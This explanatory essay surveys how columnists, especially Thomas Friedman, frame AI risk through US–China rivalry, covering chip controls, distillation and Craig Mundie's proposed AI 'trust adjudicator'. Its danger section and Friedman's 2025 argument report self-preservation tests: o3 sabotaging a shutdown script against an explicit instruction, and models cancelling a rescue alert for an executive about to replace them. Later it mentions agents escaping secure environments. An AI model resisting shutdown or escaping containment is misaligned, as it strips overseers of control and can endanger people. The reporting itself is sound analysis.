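# How foreign-affairs columnists have framed AI risk through United States–China relations

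## The writers, the dangers they name and the events they wrote about

Since 2023, foreign-affairs writers have treated advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as an issue in relations between the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading AI models. They usually write about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They disagree about how the rivalry between the two countries should affect the response to these models' dangers.

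Most of the columnists lean toward one of two positions. Some make a race-to-win argument that the greatest AI danger is China taking the lead, so the United States must stay ahead. Others make a trust-building argument that AI endangers both countries, so the two must agree on shared limits even while they compete.

### Who is writing

A columnist has a regular signed slot in a publication, a guest op-ed is a one-off signed piece by an outsider, and an editorial is the unsigned view of the publication. Readers also take editorials in newspapers run by the Chinese Communist Party as a guide to the party's position. The most prominent columnist to write about AI and China is Thomas Friedman, who has written the foreign-affairs column of The New York Times since 1995.

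The labels matter because many of the best-known "win the race" articles are not columns. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote one as a guest in The Washington Post in July 2024. Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, wrote another as a guest in The Wall Street Journal in January 2025 with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term.

Executives have differing commercial interests. AI developers compete with Chinese laboratories and gain when those laboratories run short of chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, would like to sell to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that restrictions shut American firms out of a huge market and speed up China's drive to make its own chips, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis from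 CSIS, a Washington research institute. These interests do not make the executives' arguments wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

Researchers at policy institutes write at greater length and often spell out steps in an argument that a newspaper column skips. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the race-to-win case in nearly its purest form. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, takes the opposite view. Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. He wants a détente built on AI arms control,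 meaning agreements between rivals that limit weapons or their use.

Officials, like columnists, describe AI as a race. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens with the claim that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In May 2026, Trump postponed an order that would have set up voluntary government review of new models, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted nothing to get in the way of that. He signed a weaker version on June 2, as Ferguson recounts.

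### Four dangers

Misuse is harm caused by people who deliberately use AI to attack, deceive or kill. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to spy on about thirty organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Dodge and Hochberg report that the tool carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign by itself and that roughly four of the break-ins succeeded. CSIS calls it the first documented espionage campaign of its kind to run largely without human involvement. The case can be used to support more than one argument because the attackers were Chinese and the model was American.

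Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against the intentions of those who built or run them. The evidence foreign-affairs writers cite comes mostly from tests. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested whether several models would let a script shut them down. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. The setting was contrived and nobody was harmed, but the 7 runs are more troubling because the model disobeyed a plain order. Dodge and Hochberg, who describe the test in their paper, disclose that Anthropic's Claude model largely wrote that part and that they edited it.

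The most extreme form of this worry is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every mental task. Ferguson borrows a comparison with horses from another historian, Matthew Lowenstein. The number of horses on American farms fell from a peak of roughly 20 million between 1910 and 1920 to 1.6 million in 1974, because engines had made them unnecessary. Lowenstein argues that once superintelligence exists, people, like horses, would live only as long as something more intelligent allowed, and that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that would reliably care for them.

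Escalation means that a crisis or war between states grows because of AI or the fear of it. The example here has to be hypothetical. During a standoff over Taiwan, an AI warning system classifies a military exercise as the start of an attack, and commanders, who have only minutes to check the result, act on it. Fear alone could do similar damage if one government struck first because it believed the other was about to gain a decisive advantage.

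The last danger is that an authoritarian government gains the lead in AI and uses it to control its own people and impose its will on other countries. The usual example is surveillance in China. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Thea Rozman Kendler, then a senior official at the US Commerce Department, accused Beijing of using its supercomputers and AI to "monitor, track, and surveil their own citizens" and to modernize its military. Domestic surveillance is already happening, but the race-to-win argument relies heavily on a forecast of domination abroad.

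### Terms from security policy and from AI

In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look like threats to another, which then responds in kind. American chip policy fits the pattern. Washington presents its limits as protection against Chinese weapons built with American technology. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reported that Chinese officials rebuked Washington for "restrictions and pressure" on AI. If Beijing then builds up its own chip industry, and Washington takes that as a sign of hostile intent, the contest can grow without either government wanting it to.

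Export controls are legal limits on selling technology abroad, here chiefly advanced chips and the machines that make them. Under rules issued in October 2022, a company needs a license from the US government to ship certain high-performance chips, or computers that contain them, to China. The rules also cover some products made outside the United States, and they restrict the help Americans may give advanced Chinese chip plants. A plant counts as advanced if, for example, it makes logic chips (the kind that do the calculating) with the modern transistor designs of the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or finer. If a Chinese company owns the plant, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews its suppliers' license applications with a "presumption of denial", which means it will normally refuse them.

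The reasoning is that training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, so a country that cannot get them will struggle to build one on its own. The policy later loosened. In December 2025, Trump signaled that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. By the following May, reportedly none had reached China, which CSIS attributes to the Chinese authorities' limits on purchases.

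Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains the second model to produce similar answers. This costs far less than training a model to the same ability from scratch. Developers do it openly with their own models. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) distilled six smaller models from R1 and invited everyone else to distill R1 too.

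The dispute is over distillation without permission. Three major American developers have reported such "distillation attacks", and the US government has accused China of carrying them out. Chip controls offer little protection because a laboratory can learn from a model trained on chips it could not buy. CSIS therefore treats chips and distillation as separate weak points.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model answers. A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on servers it controls, so it can refuse a request or cut off a user. Once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw them, which makes misuse harder to prevent. Open weights can also extend China's influence, since businesses anywhere can build products on an open-weight Chinese model without asking permission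 or paying for it.

### Timeline

- October 7, 2022: The US Commerce Department announces its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines for China.
- November 30, 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which introduces the general public to conversational AI.
- May 14, 2024: American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva for their governments' first dialogue on AI risk.
- November 16, 2024: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirm the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
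- January 20, 2025: DeepSeek releases R1. On January 27 Nvidia suffers the largest one-day loss of market value of any company in US history, as Nusca (2025), in *DeepSeek*, reported the next morning.
- July 23, 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes its focus as American supremacy over China in AI.
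- July 26, 2025: A conference in Shanghai issues the rival Chinese plan, which is available as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025).
- November 13, 2025: Anthropic reports the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude Code.
- April 7, 2026: Anthropic discloses that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, has found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software.
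- May 2026: Trump meets Xi in Beijing, on the first visit to China by a US president since Trump's own in 2017.
- September 23–25, 2026: Xi visits Washington for a three-day summit, which ended with tea at the White House, according to Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives*. The governments announce a day later that they will set up a channel for AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported.
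- November 19, 2026: At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposes global AI rules and Xi urges the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### The events in more detail

The Geneva talks grew out of a summit at Woodside, California, in November 2023, where Biden and Xi agreed that experts from both governments should meet about the risks of advanced AI. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign-affairs office. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) describes a "candid and constructive" exchange on how each country manages AI risk, and says the Americans raised China's misuse of AI. It mentions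 no agreement but says the United States wants to keep talking.

Six months later in Lima, the two presidents went a little further and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The readout doesn't define human control or provide a way to verify it. Still, the statement is more specific than the surrounding pledges to improve AI safety and to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", and a government could at least be caught violating it.

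DeepSeek's R1 cast doubt on another assumption, that American companies had a comfortable lead. DeepSeek announced that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 model in mathematics, programming and reasoning. It charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one) and released the weights for free. The press reported a training cost below $6 million, which excluded earlier research and experiments. Investors sold Nvidia shares, and the company lost about $589 billion in market value in a day. Dodge and Hochberg say DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained on the outputs of Western models despite a ban on such use, though they cite no evidence. By May 2026, CSIS measured the American lead in months.

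The two action plans of July 2025 gave advocates of each position an official text to quote. The American plan calls for faster innovation, more infrastructure and diplomacy that serves American leadership. The Chinese plan describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity" and appeals to "global solidarity". At the Shanghai conference, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see that proposal as a bid to write the rules in Beijing. They are nearly as unhappy with the American plan, which by their count mentions China twice, neither time with concern about Beijing's political aims.

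Mythos Preview made the danger of misuse much more concrete. It found zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers do not know about and have no fix for, in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system, for 27 years. Anthropic gave a selected group of defenders access to Mythos Preview. Dodge and Hochberg argue that this only delayed the spread of the capability, and that a single private firm can now produce the means of cyberattack on a scale that states cannot match. The flaws exposed both China and the United States, because people in the two countries run much of the same software.

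## Thomas Friedman's case that AI should bring Washington and Beijing together

Thomas Friedman developed his argument for building trust between the United States and China over several years of columns in The New York Times. His conclusion that the two rivals need each other stayed much the same, but his reasons changed. In 2023 he wrote mostly about trade and trust, and AI was a side issue. By May 2026 his main fear was that a couple of people with a laptop could use AI to cripple a country.

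### A quarrel about trust

In the spring of 2023, Friedman went to Beijing for the China Development Forum, an annual meeting of officials, business leaders and a few journalists. On that trip, which also took him to Taiwan, he asked investors, analysts and officials what the United States and China were fighting about. Many weren't sure, but they blamed the other side.

Friedman's own answer, in The New York Times' *America, China and a Crisis of Trust* (2023), depends on a distinction between "shallow" and "deep" goods. Shallow goods include shoes, socks and solar panels; an American can wear Chinese socks without caring who governs China. Software, microchips and phone networks are deep because they reach into homes and industries, and whoever controls the software can turn them from tools into weapons. For about thirty years China mostly sold America shallow goods and bought deep ones.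 Then the Chinese company Huawei offered to build 5G networks in the United States. Washington banned Huawei, and Americans paid more for equipment from Ericsson and Nokia, which they trusted.

Friedman found a model of trust at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips. TSMC promises never to design its own chips or show one customer's designs to another, so Apple and Nvidia can give it their most valuable plans. The example shows the value of trust but is a poor guide to diplomacy, because TSMC earns trust by staying out of its customers' business, an option the United States and China do not have with each other.

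Friedman puts most of the blame on Beijing. In his account, Xi centralized power, spread surveillance and cracked down on Hong Kong just as trade came to depend on trust. He also reports Beijing's view that Washington could not bear a strong competitor and used its control of advanced chips to hold China back. He writes that if the United States does not aim to topple the Communist Party, it should make that "crystal clear".

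AI takes up only a few paragraphs of this column, and Friedman does not yet ask for an agreement about it. He predicts that censorship will make Chinese chatbots less productive, since they must always work out what to suppress. DeepSeek's R1, released less than two years later, is evidence against that prediction, at least in mathematics and programming.

### AI becomes the reason to talk

A week before the 2024 presidential election, Friedman (2024) cited AI as a key reason to vote for Kamala Harris in *A Harris Presidency Is the Only Way to Stay Ahead of A.I*. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably emerge within four years. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but Friedman meant a system better than any human at physics, medicine, Shakespeare and many other subjects at once.

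Friedman borrowed his framework from *Genesis*, a book by Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft. They describe two "alignment problems". Engineers must align AI's actions with human values, and governments must align with one another so that they can act together. Friedman wanted the next president to build a global coalition, and he considered Trump "intellectually and temperamentally unsuited" to the job. The column mentions China once, alongside the European Union, as a power that might write the rules without America, and not yet as a partner.

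Two months later, after Trump's victory and a return trip to Beijing and Shanghai, Friedman had come to see China as indispensable. In *What I Learned Most From My Trip to China*, he names runaway AI, climate change and the disorder spreading from collapsing states as the great challenges of the time, and argues that only the United States and China together can offer any hope of managing them. He was also alarmed at how little contact remained between the two countries. About 1,100 American students were in China, down from around 15,000 a decade earlier.

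Friedman proposed a new Shanghai Communiqué. The original, from Richard Nixon's visit in 1972, set terms for restoring relations even though the two governments disagreed about Taiwan. In the new one, Washington and Beijing would commit to rules for AI that the rest of the world would have to follow. Every AI system would contain algorithms that stop "bad actors" from using it for destruction and stop the system from destroying the people who built it. No developer can guarantee either outcome, and Friedman does not explain how the algorithms would work. He also calls AGI "a sentient machine", which confuses intelligence with the capacity to feel.

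Friedman cited the Lima statement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons as proof that agreement was possible, and he treats it as a first step. American officials told him that its 17 words took months to negotiate. This suggests that broader rules could take even longer, because neither president had any obvious reason to want a machine making that decision, and rules for every AI system would require far more of both.

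Another column from the same trip, about Elon Musk and Taylor Swift, drew a scathing reply from Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. Common Dreams accepts Friedman's report that China has leapt ahead in high-tech manufacturing but accuses him of writing clickbait that trades on the success of billionaires. This criticism of his journalism does not affect the case for shared AI rules.

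### The 2025 argument, step by step

Friedman made the argument most fully in *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, in September 2025. It begins with AI spreading into ordinary objects, which he explains by comparing the flow of ideas to water. Before the printing press, ideas barely moved, like molecules in ice, and afterwards they flowed freely. He says AI is now turning intelligence into steam, which will seep into watches, toasters, cars and pacemakers, all of them connected and collecting data.

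Friedman imagines needing a hip replacement when the best one in the world is made in China and contains Chinese AI that learns how the patient moves and adjusts the joint in real time. He would not let a surgeon implant it unless the United States and China had agreed to build a common set of ethical rules into every AI device that either country makes. A regulator can test the design of an ordinary artificial hip and know what the patient is getting, because it has no software to change. But a hip that keeps learning over a network may behave differently a year after the operation, and someone abroad may be able to alter it.

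Friedman calls AI the first "quadruple-use" technology. A hammer is "dual-use" because a person can build a house with it or smash one. People can also use AI well or badly, but AI can behave well or badly on its own too. For example, a robot might decide for itself whether to mow its owner's lawn or tear up the neighbor's.

As evidence, Friedman quotes Bloomberg's account of an experiment by researchers working with Anthropic. The researchers told leading models that an executive was about to replace them, and then that the executive was lying unconscious in a server room with lethal temperature and oxygen levels. The models could cancel the rescue alert but had been told to cancel only false alarms. More than half canceled it. Friedman concludes that AI models are "getting better at scheming against us". The result supports a narrower claim, because the researchers designed the scenario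 to elicit this behavior and a single experiment cannot show whether models are getting better or worse at scheming.

Friedman expects AI to strengthen thieves, hackers and terrorists so much that they will destabilize the United States and China long before the two countries go to war with each other. He imagines an illiterate farmer in India learning from a phone exactly when to plant and how much to water, while someone else could use the same technology to poison every seed in the region.

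Friedman uses TikTok to connect these dangers to trade. In 2020 Trump demanded that the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, sell it or face a ban in the United States, because it collected "vast swaths of information" that might reach Beijing. Friedman argues that once AI is in everything, everything will resemble TikTok. Jet engines, power grids and artificial hips will all gather data and send it to whoever controls the servers. He expects Americans and Chinese to refuse each other's versions of these products.

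In March 2025, Friedman joked to a group of economists in Beijing about where he thought U.S.–China trade was heading. He said he had dreamed that it was 2030 and that America could sell China only soybeans, while China could sell America only soy sauce. By his own figure, the two countries were trading almost $600 billion worth of goods a year at the time.

The weakest step in Friedman's argument is the claim that distrust of AI products will reduce trade between the two countries. His own account of Huawei is evidence against it, since Americans bought their network equipment elsewhere and he reports that trade between the two countries set a record in 2022. Governments can also deal with the risk product by product, for example by requiring a device to keep its data on local servers. His best answer is that Huawei was an exception only because few goods were "deep" enough to raise questions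 of trust. If AI does get into toasters and shoes, a growing share of the $600 billion in trade will consist of products that one country or the other distrusts.

Friedman's remedy is "co-opetition", in which the two countries compete to build the best AI and cooperate to prevent the worst outcomes. Any AI would have to obey the laws of its host country, wherever its makers were. To enforce this, he and Mundie propose a "trust adjudicator", a component inside each AI system that would approve or block its actions. Other countries could join this zone of trusted AI, and those that refused the rules would lose access to it. Without such an arrangement, he expects a slow drift toward "digital autarky", in which every nation walls off its own AI and innovation suffers.

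### From smart hips to hackers

Seven months later Anthropic disclosed what Mythos Preview could do, and Friedman rebuilt his case around the danger of such capabilities. In The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), written the week before Trump met Xi in Beijing, he drops the smart hip, the soy sauce and the trust adjudicator. The threat he describes is now "two guys in a cave" with a laptop, the latest AI models and a satellite link, who could attack any society's critical infrastructure. He says little about machines that act on their own, which were half of the "quadruple-use" argument, beyond a passing reference to a new "species".

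According to Mundie, the two governments had for years planted malicious software in each other's networks, but each held back from using it because the other could retaliate. If China cut off Washington's power, America could do the same to Beijing. The threat of retaliation does little to deter a small group that has no power grid to lose. Since American and Chinese companies were the first to build AI with these abilities, Mundie says, the two countries must take the lead in controlling its distribution and building defenses.

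Both the danger and the request were now narrower. Mundie wanted the two governments to come together "if only on this narrow issue". Friedman wanted them to work with seven companies he calls the I7: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta from the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance from China. This proposal followed from his point in 2025 that private companies, not governments, create AI. He also called Trump "very wise" for reportedly considering government oversight of new models before their release, a plan that Trump soon weakened.

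The narrower case is stronger than the soy-sauce argument because it depends on something AI companies had already reported rather than on a forecast. It also does not require Washington and Beijing to share any values, since both want to keep the power on.

American and Chinese interests still differ in ways Friedman does not address. Governments also use AI for hacking, as the Claude Code espionage campaign showed, and a government that gains from such tools will be slow to restrict them. Friedman wrote in December 2024 that he hoped America was doing to China whatever China was doing to it in cyberspace. Controlling distribution would also mean asking DeepSeek to stop releasing the weights of its most capable models, and he does not say what the company would get in return.

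By September 2026, AI systems acting on their own were in the news again. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) describes a string of incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, sits on the board of a political action committee that campaigns for AI guardrails.

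On September 23, as Xi's visit to Washington began, the Argentine newspaper La Nación published Friedman's (2026) *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad* ("Controlling AI is now more important than the rivalry"), which urges Trump and Xi to cooperate before a crisis forces them to act too late. Friedman opens with Trump's prediction in early 2020 that the coronavirus would miraculously disappear by April, presumably to warn against waiting for a danger to pass. In the 2025 column, he had expected the two countries to compete and cooperate "with equal energy", so the new headline suggests that his priorities have changed. This is thin evidence, however, because editors usually write headlines.

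His tone toward the companies also hardened. In *Es hora de dar la voz de alarma sobre la IA*, published in Uruguay's El País on October 1, Friedman (2026) accuses the big AI companies of both countries of not being candid about how little they understand the power of their own models. In May, he had wanted companies like these to join the discussions. If he is right, governments cannot simply take the companies' word for what a model can do.

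In *El gran cambio que se viene en las relaciones USA-China*, Friedman (2026) predicted in November that the two countries would fully grasp the scale of AI in 2027. His deadlines are hard to check. In September 2025 he put the world at 211.9 degrees Fahrenheit, a tenth of a degree short of boiling, and in May 2026 he said there was "no more road". Readers cannot tell from these images what would count as missing the deadline. He predicted the direction of events better, since hacking tools of the kind he had feared appeared within a year.

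### Objections and Friedman's replies

In his 2025 column, Friedman imagines a hawkish reader asking whether he is crazy, when Democrats and Republicans compete to denounce Beijing and America needs to reach superintelligence before China does. Friedman accepts that the first country to get there will gain extraordinary economic and military advantages, and that neither government will therefore be eager to slow its own companies. But he argues that AI will have too much effect within and between the two countries for each to go its own way. On this view, a country could win the race and still suffer from AI-equipped criminals, machines that misbehave and products that nobody trusts.

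A harder objection is that no agreement is available. On the day La Nación published Friedman's appeal, Goddard (2026), in *Don't Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*, quoted a former Trump administration official who had told Politico anonymously, "There isn't a deal to be had on AI." The official doubted that there ever would be one. After the summit, Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, complained that both governments and the AI industry had chosen "ceremony over action".

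Friedman had anticipated this in 2025, when he wrote of his own plan that "it may be impossible." He reasoned that the machines may already be getting smart enough to evade ethical controls, and that Americans may be too divided, among themselves and from the rest of the world, to build a shared framework. He does not mention that Beijing might refuse the deal or cheat on it, which is the reason most of his opponents would give.

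Friedman still thinks the two countries have to try. He asks skeptics what the world will look like in five years without any such mechanism, and invites anyone with a better idea to propose it. He also recalls the early days of social media, when Americans listened to Mark Zuckerberg's advice to "move fast and break things" and left the platforms largely unregulated. These are good reasons to do something about AI, but they don't show that the United States should seek an agreement with China. Advocates of the race-to-win argument believe they already have a better idea.

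A shared danger does not produce cooperation by itself. Friedman opens his 2025 column by claiming that AI "will force" the United States and China together and that they will have no choice. Yet in May 2026 he admitted that governments had been able to postpone collaboration, or get by with little of it, on climate change, pandemics and other cross-border problems. He believes AI-powered hacking is different because it is arriving too fast for delay. That speed may make delay more harmful, but governments have put off dealing with serious problems before.

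Another objection is that China is not America's equal. Harsanyi (2026), in *China is not our peer*, calls the idea that it is "wishful or misguided thinking", at least as long as the United States keeps a free and open economy. Friedman often writes as if the two "AI superpowers" were evenly matched, but his argument doesn't depend on parity. It requires only that China be able to build dangerous systems, which it can do even if its laboratories are some months behind.

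### Reliance on Craig Mundie

Mundie does not appear in the 2023 column. By October 2024 Friedman was describing "tutorials" with him, and in 2025 he called Mundie a friend, an AI adviser and a partner in forming the thesis. In May 2026 he called Mundie his "tutor and partner" in thinking about the new threat. Friedman says he relied heavily on Mundie's thinking.

Friedman's 2025 case relies too heavily on one person, Mundie. He explains how AI systems acquired abilities that nobody programmed, calls the superintelligent machine a new species, and designs the remedy. He is also the source for the claim that China would be interested. Friedman cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, but only to describe the danger. Hinton compares AI to a tiger cub that may want to kill its owner when it grows up. No independent engineer, arms-control negotiator or specialist on China assesses the plan.

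In October 2024, Friedman disclosed that Mundie still advised Microsoft and sat on the board of Planet Word, a museum founded by Friedman's wife. In his columns of September 2025 and May 2026, Friedman mentioned Mundie's former job at Microsoft but neither of these ties. Nothing suggests that they shaped Mundie's advice, but he was proposing a new component for every AI system in the world, and Microsoft is one of the companies that would have to build it.

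Mundie is one of the few technologists who have taken part in a dialogue on AI between American and Chinese experts, which makes his testimony useful. He told Friedman that the Chinese often seem to him far more worried about the downsides of AI than many people in American industry or government. But this is one person's impression of unnamed people, who may have little influence over what Xi decides.

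### What China would want

Friedman quoted Chinese sources less as AI became central to his columns. In 2023 he quoted Hu Xijin, a blogger with almost 25 million followers, who told him that America could not contain China and should not try to stop its development. In December 2024 he quoted David Daokui Li, an economist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, on why many Chinese feel they understand Trump. He quoted no one from China in his long September 2025 column or his May 2026 column.

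Friedman also came to write less about the interests that Chinese officials raise. Neither of those two columns mentions Taiwan or American export controls on chips, though he had reported Beijing's resentment of American policy on both in 2023. An agreement would probably have to deal with chips in some way. Friedman explains at length why China should fear AI, but not what America would offer China or refuse to give up.

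Friedman may also assume too readily that the two countries want the same thing from AI. In December 2024 he wrote that Chinese companies concentrated more on industrial production and surveillance. Nine months later he described the two countries as competing for superintelligence, and he assumed that Xi "undoubtedly" felt as Trump did about winning. In May 2026 Kyle Chan, an expert on China and AI, said on Times columnist Ross Douthat's podcast, Interesting Times, that the United States has a particular focus on AGI and on something approaching superintelligence, and that China's approach is "quite different". If Chan is right, warnings about superintelligent machines will probably move Beijing less than warnings about attacks on its power grid, which is another reason to prefer Friedman's narrow request of May 2026.

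## The shared AI referee that Friedman and Mundie propose

Craig Mundie's trust adjudicator is a referee inside each AI system that would approve or block its actions under shared rules. Under the plan, which Friedman set out in a September 2025 column, the United States and China would put the referee into every AI-enabled system they build together.

The plan has three principles. The first is that only AI can regulate AI, because human institutions are too slow. Friedman says that using twentieth-century institutions to govern a fleet of autonomous drones is like asking a dog to regulate the New York Stock Exchange. The second is the shared AI adjudicator. The third is negotiations modeled on nuclear arms control, with one working group for the technology, one for laws and one for diplomacy.

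Mundie had reached the first principle well before the column. In a 2025 interview with the American business program Marketplace, *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements*, he recalled that about six years earlier he had started working with Sam Altman and others at OpenAI on how to keep AI good for humanity in the long run. He and a couple of others saw no way to govern such systems without using an AI. He spent about four years on a broader plan, and said that some of the people involved later built prototypes.

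In an interview with Thoman in *AI Will Transform the World*, he argues that society has to impose requirements on AI instead of letting developers write the rules and relying on each company's best effort.

### One decision, step by step

Mundie calls the adjudicator "essentially a wrapper around an existing AI" in remarks that MacFie, in *Craig Mundie and Tom Friedman on global AI governance*, posted to a mailing list for internet researchers. Together with the column, they suggest the following procedure:

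1. A person gives the AI an instruction, or the AI starts something by itself. It prepares an output, such as an email, a payment or a command to a motor.
2. The wrapper holds the output back and examines it along with the input that led to it.
3. The referee looks up the rules of the country where the AI is operating. If a written law there settles the matter, the law decides.
4. If no written law applies, the referee turns to doxa, a Greek word that Friedman uses for moral beliefs people share without writing them down, such as honesty, fairness and respect for human life.
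5. If the output passes, the referee signs it and the system carries it out. Otherwise the referee withholds its signature and the action does not happen.

The signature is presumably a cryptographic code that lets other machines check who approved the output and whether anyone has changed it since.

The laws would come from what Mundie calls a "giant curated wiki". Each country would choose people to enter its rules on its own page, without having to negotiate them with anyone. This cleverly avoids an argument, since American and Chinese diplomats could spend decades on a joint moral code for AI. But it lets each government write exceptions for itself. A country that allows its spies to break into foreign networks could enter that permission, and the referee would approve the break-ins. The legal working group would also have to decide which country's page applies when the user, the server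 and the victim are all in different countries.

### A fraud and a leaflet

Friedman lists fraud and identity theft among the things every country outlaws. If a user asked an AI agent to email a thousand pensioners in the name of their bank and ask for their passwords, a referee in Chicago and another in Shanghai would consult different pages of the wiki, but both should block the emails without needing to consider doxa.

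The facts are harder to establish than the law. A real bank also writes to its customers, and a company may send its own staff a fake scam to train them. Both messages could be worded almost exactly like a real scam. To tell them apart, the referee would need information about who the sender is and what the sender intends, but a wrapper has access only to one system's inputs and outputs. A swindler could also split the work among several systems so that no single referee detects anything odd.

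If the user wants a leaflet calling on the Chinese Communist Party to give up power, the referee in Shanghai must block it, because China's criminal law punishes inciting subversion of state power and its 2023 rules on generative AI forbid such content. The referee in Chicago must allow the same leaflet because the First Amendment protects it. Friedman calls the referee's standard a "universal threshold", yet the result here depends on the country. The design can at least produce both results without requiring either country to adopt the other's laws.

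Many Americans would dislike the result. An American company selling AI in China would have to install a component that applies Chinese censorship to every sentence before the user sees it. Foreign companies in China already obey censorship rules, but here Washington would have helped design the tool and would call it a safeguard. Beijing would probably think the referee was working well. According to *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the Chinese government sponsors research on giving AI "values", partly to ensure that advanced AI reflects the needs of the people and the state.

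The case gets harder if a student in Chicago sends the leaflet to a cousin in Shanghai. Under Friedman's host-country rule, the student's AI could write the leaflet and the cousin's AI-equipped phone could block it. Beijing might argue that the referee in Chicago should have stopped the leaflet. Hong Kong's 2020 national security law already applies, by its terms, to offenses that foreigners commit abroad.

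The referee turns to doxa when no written law applies, but Friedman does not explain whether that includes cases where the law simply doesn't forbid something. American law, for example, prohibits little political falsehood. If the referee treats the lack of a prohibition as a gap, it will judge campaign literature for honesty and fairness, and much of it will fail. If the referee treats it as permission, it will hardly ever use doxa, because in a free country people may do whatever the law does not forbid.

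### Doxa and the 200 fables

Mundie has described the moral layer in different ways. In his column, Friedman describes two layers, written law and doxa, and treats doxa as universal. Three months earlier, in *An Interview with Craig Mundie*, Mundie (2025) described three: positive law (the laws that governments enact), natural law and doxa, by which he meant cultural norms. Cultural norms differ between countries, so doxa in that sense cannot be the universal layer that the column describes.

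A third version appears in Lang's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, a summary of a talk Mundie gave at Oxford in January 2025. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford professor, asked how an AI could learn human values without the senses and instincts people use to grasp them. Mundie suggested doxa, which Lang defines as the cross-cultural, internalized and "ineffable" assumptions that societies need to function. Ineffable assumptions can't be written into a wiki, so the referee would have to learn them from examples.

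About six months before the column, Mundie and a few colleagues tried to teach "rudimentary moral and ethical reasoning" to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, by training it on 200 fables from two countries. Mundie told Friedman that the experiment was small but showed promise. Friedman writes that he learned lying was wrong from a fable himself, the tale of George Washington and the cherry tree, which a biographer almost certainly made up.

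Friedman reports no measured result in the column. He does not name the countries or the model, or say what the model could do after the training that it could not do before. Mundie and his colleagues do not appear to have published an account. A useful test would have given the model new dilemmas before and after the training, and compared it with a model trained on 200 stories that had no moral.

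Friedman compares the training to teaching a young child who knows nothing about right and wrong. This is misleading because 200 fables are far too few to teach a model language. The team must have started with a model already trained on a great deal of text, very likely including laws, sermons and other fables. For scale, *TF1-EN-3M* (2025) offers three million machine-written fables for training small models. In its evaluations, the stories were coherent and had clear morals, but a model that can write a good fable won't necessarily refuse to help a thief.

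Other research gives some support to the idea of a shared morality. *The Morality of Probability* (2025) tested six American and Chinese models on 18 dilemmas, and all six rated outcomes that reflected care and virtue as the most moral. But the models may agree because they were trained on much of the same internet text. They also consistently rated libertarian choices lower. An American who considers individual liberty part of common morality would object to a referee with that tendency.

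The moral people draw from a fable may also depend on their culture and values, as *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) notes. One reader of the cherry tree story may conclude that honesty is a duty to everyone, and another that a son owes his father the truth. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026), which tests models on proverbs in 15 languages, is more encouraging for Mundie. It says that different societies share many values but express them in different ways.

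### Can one AI referee another?

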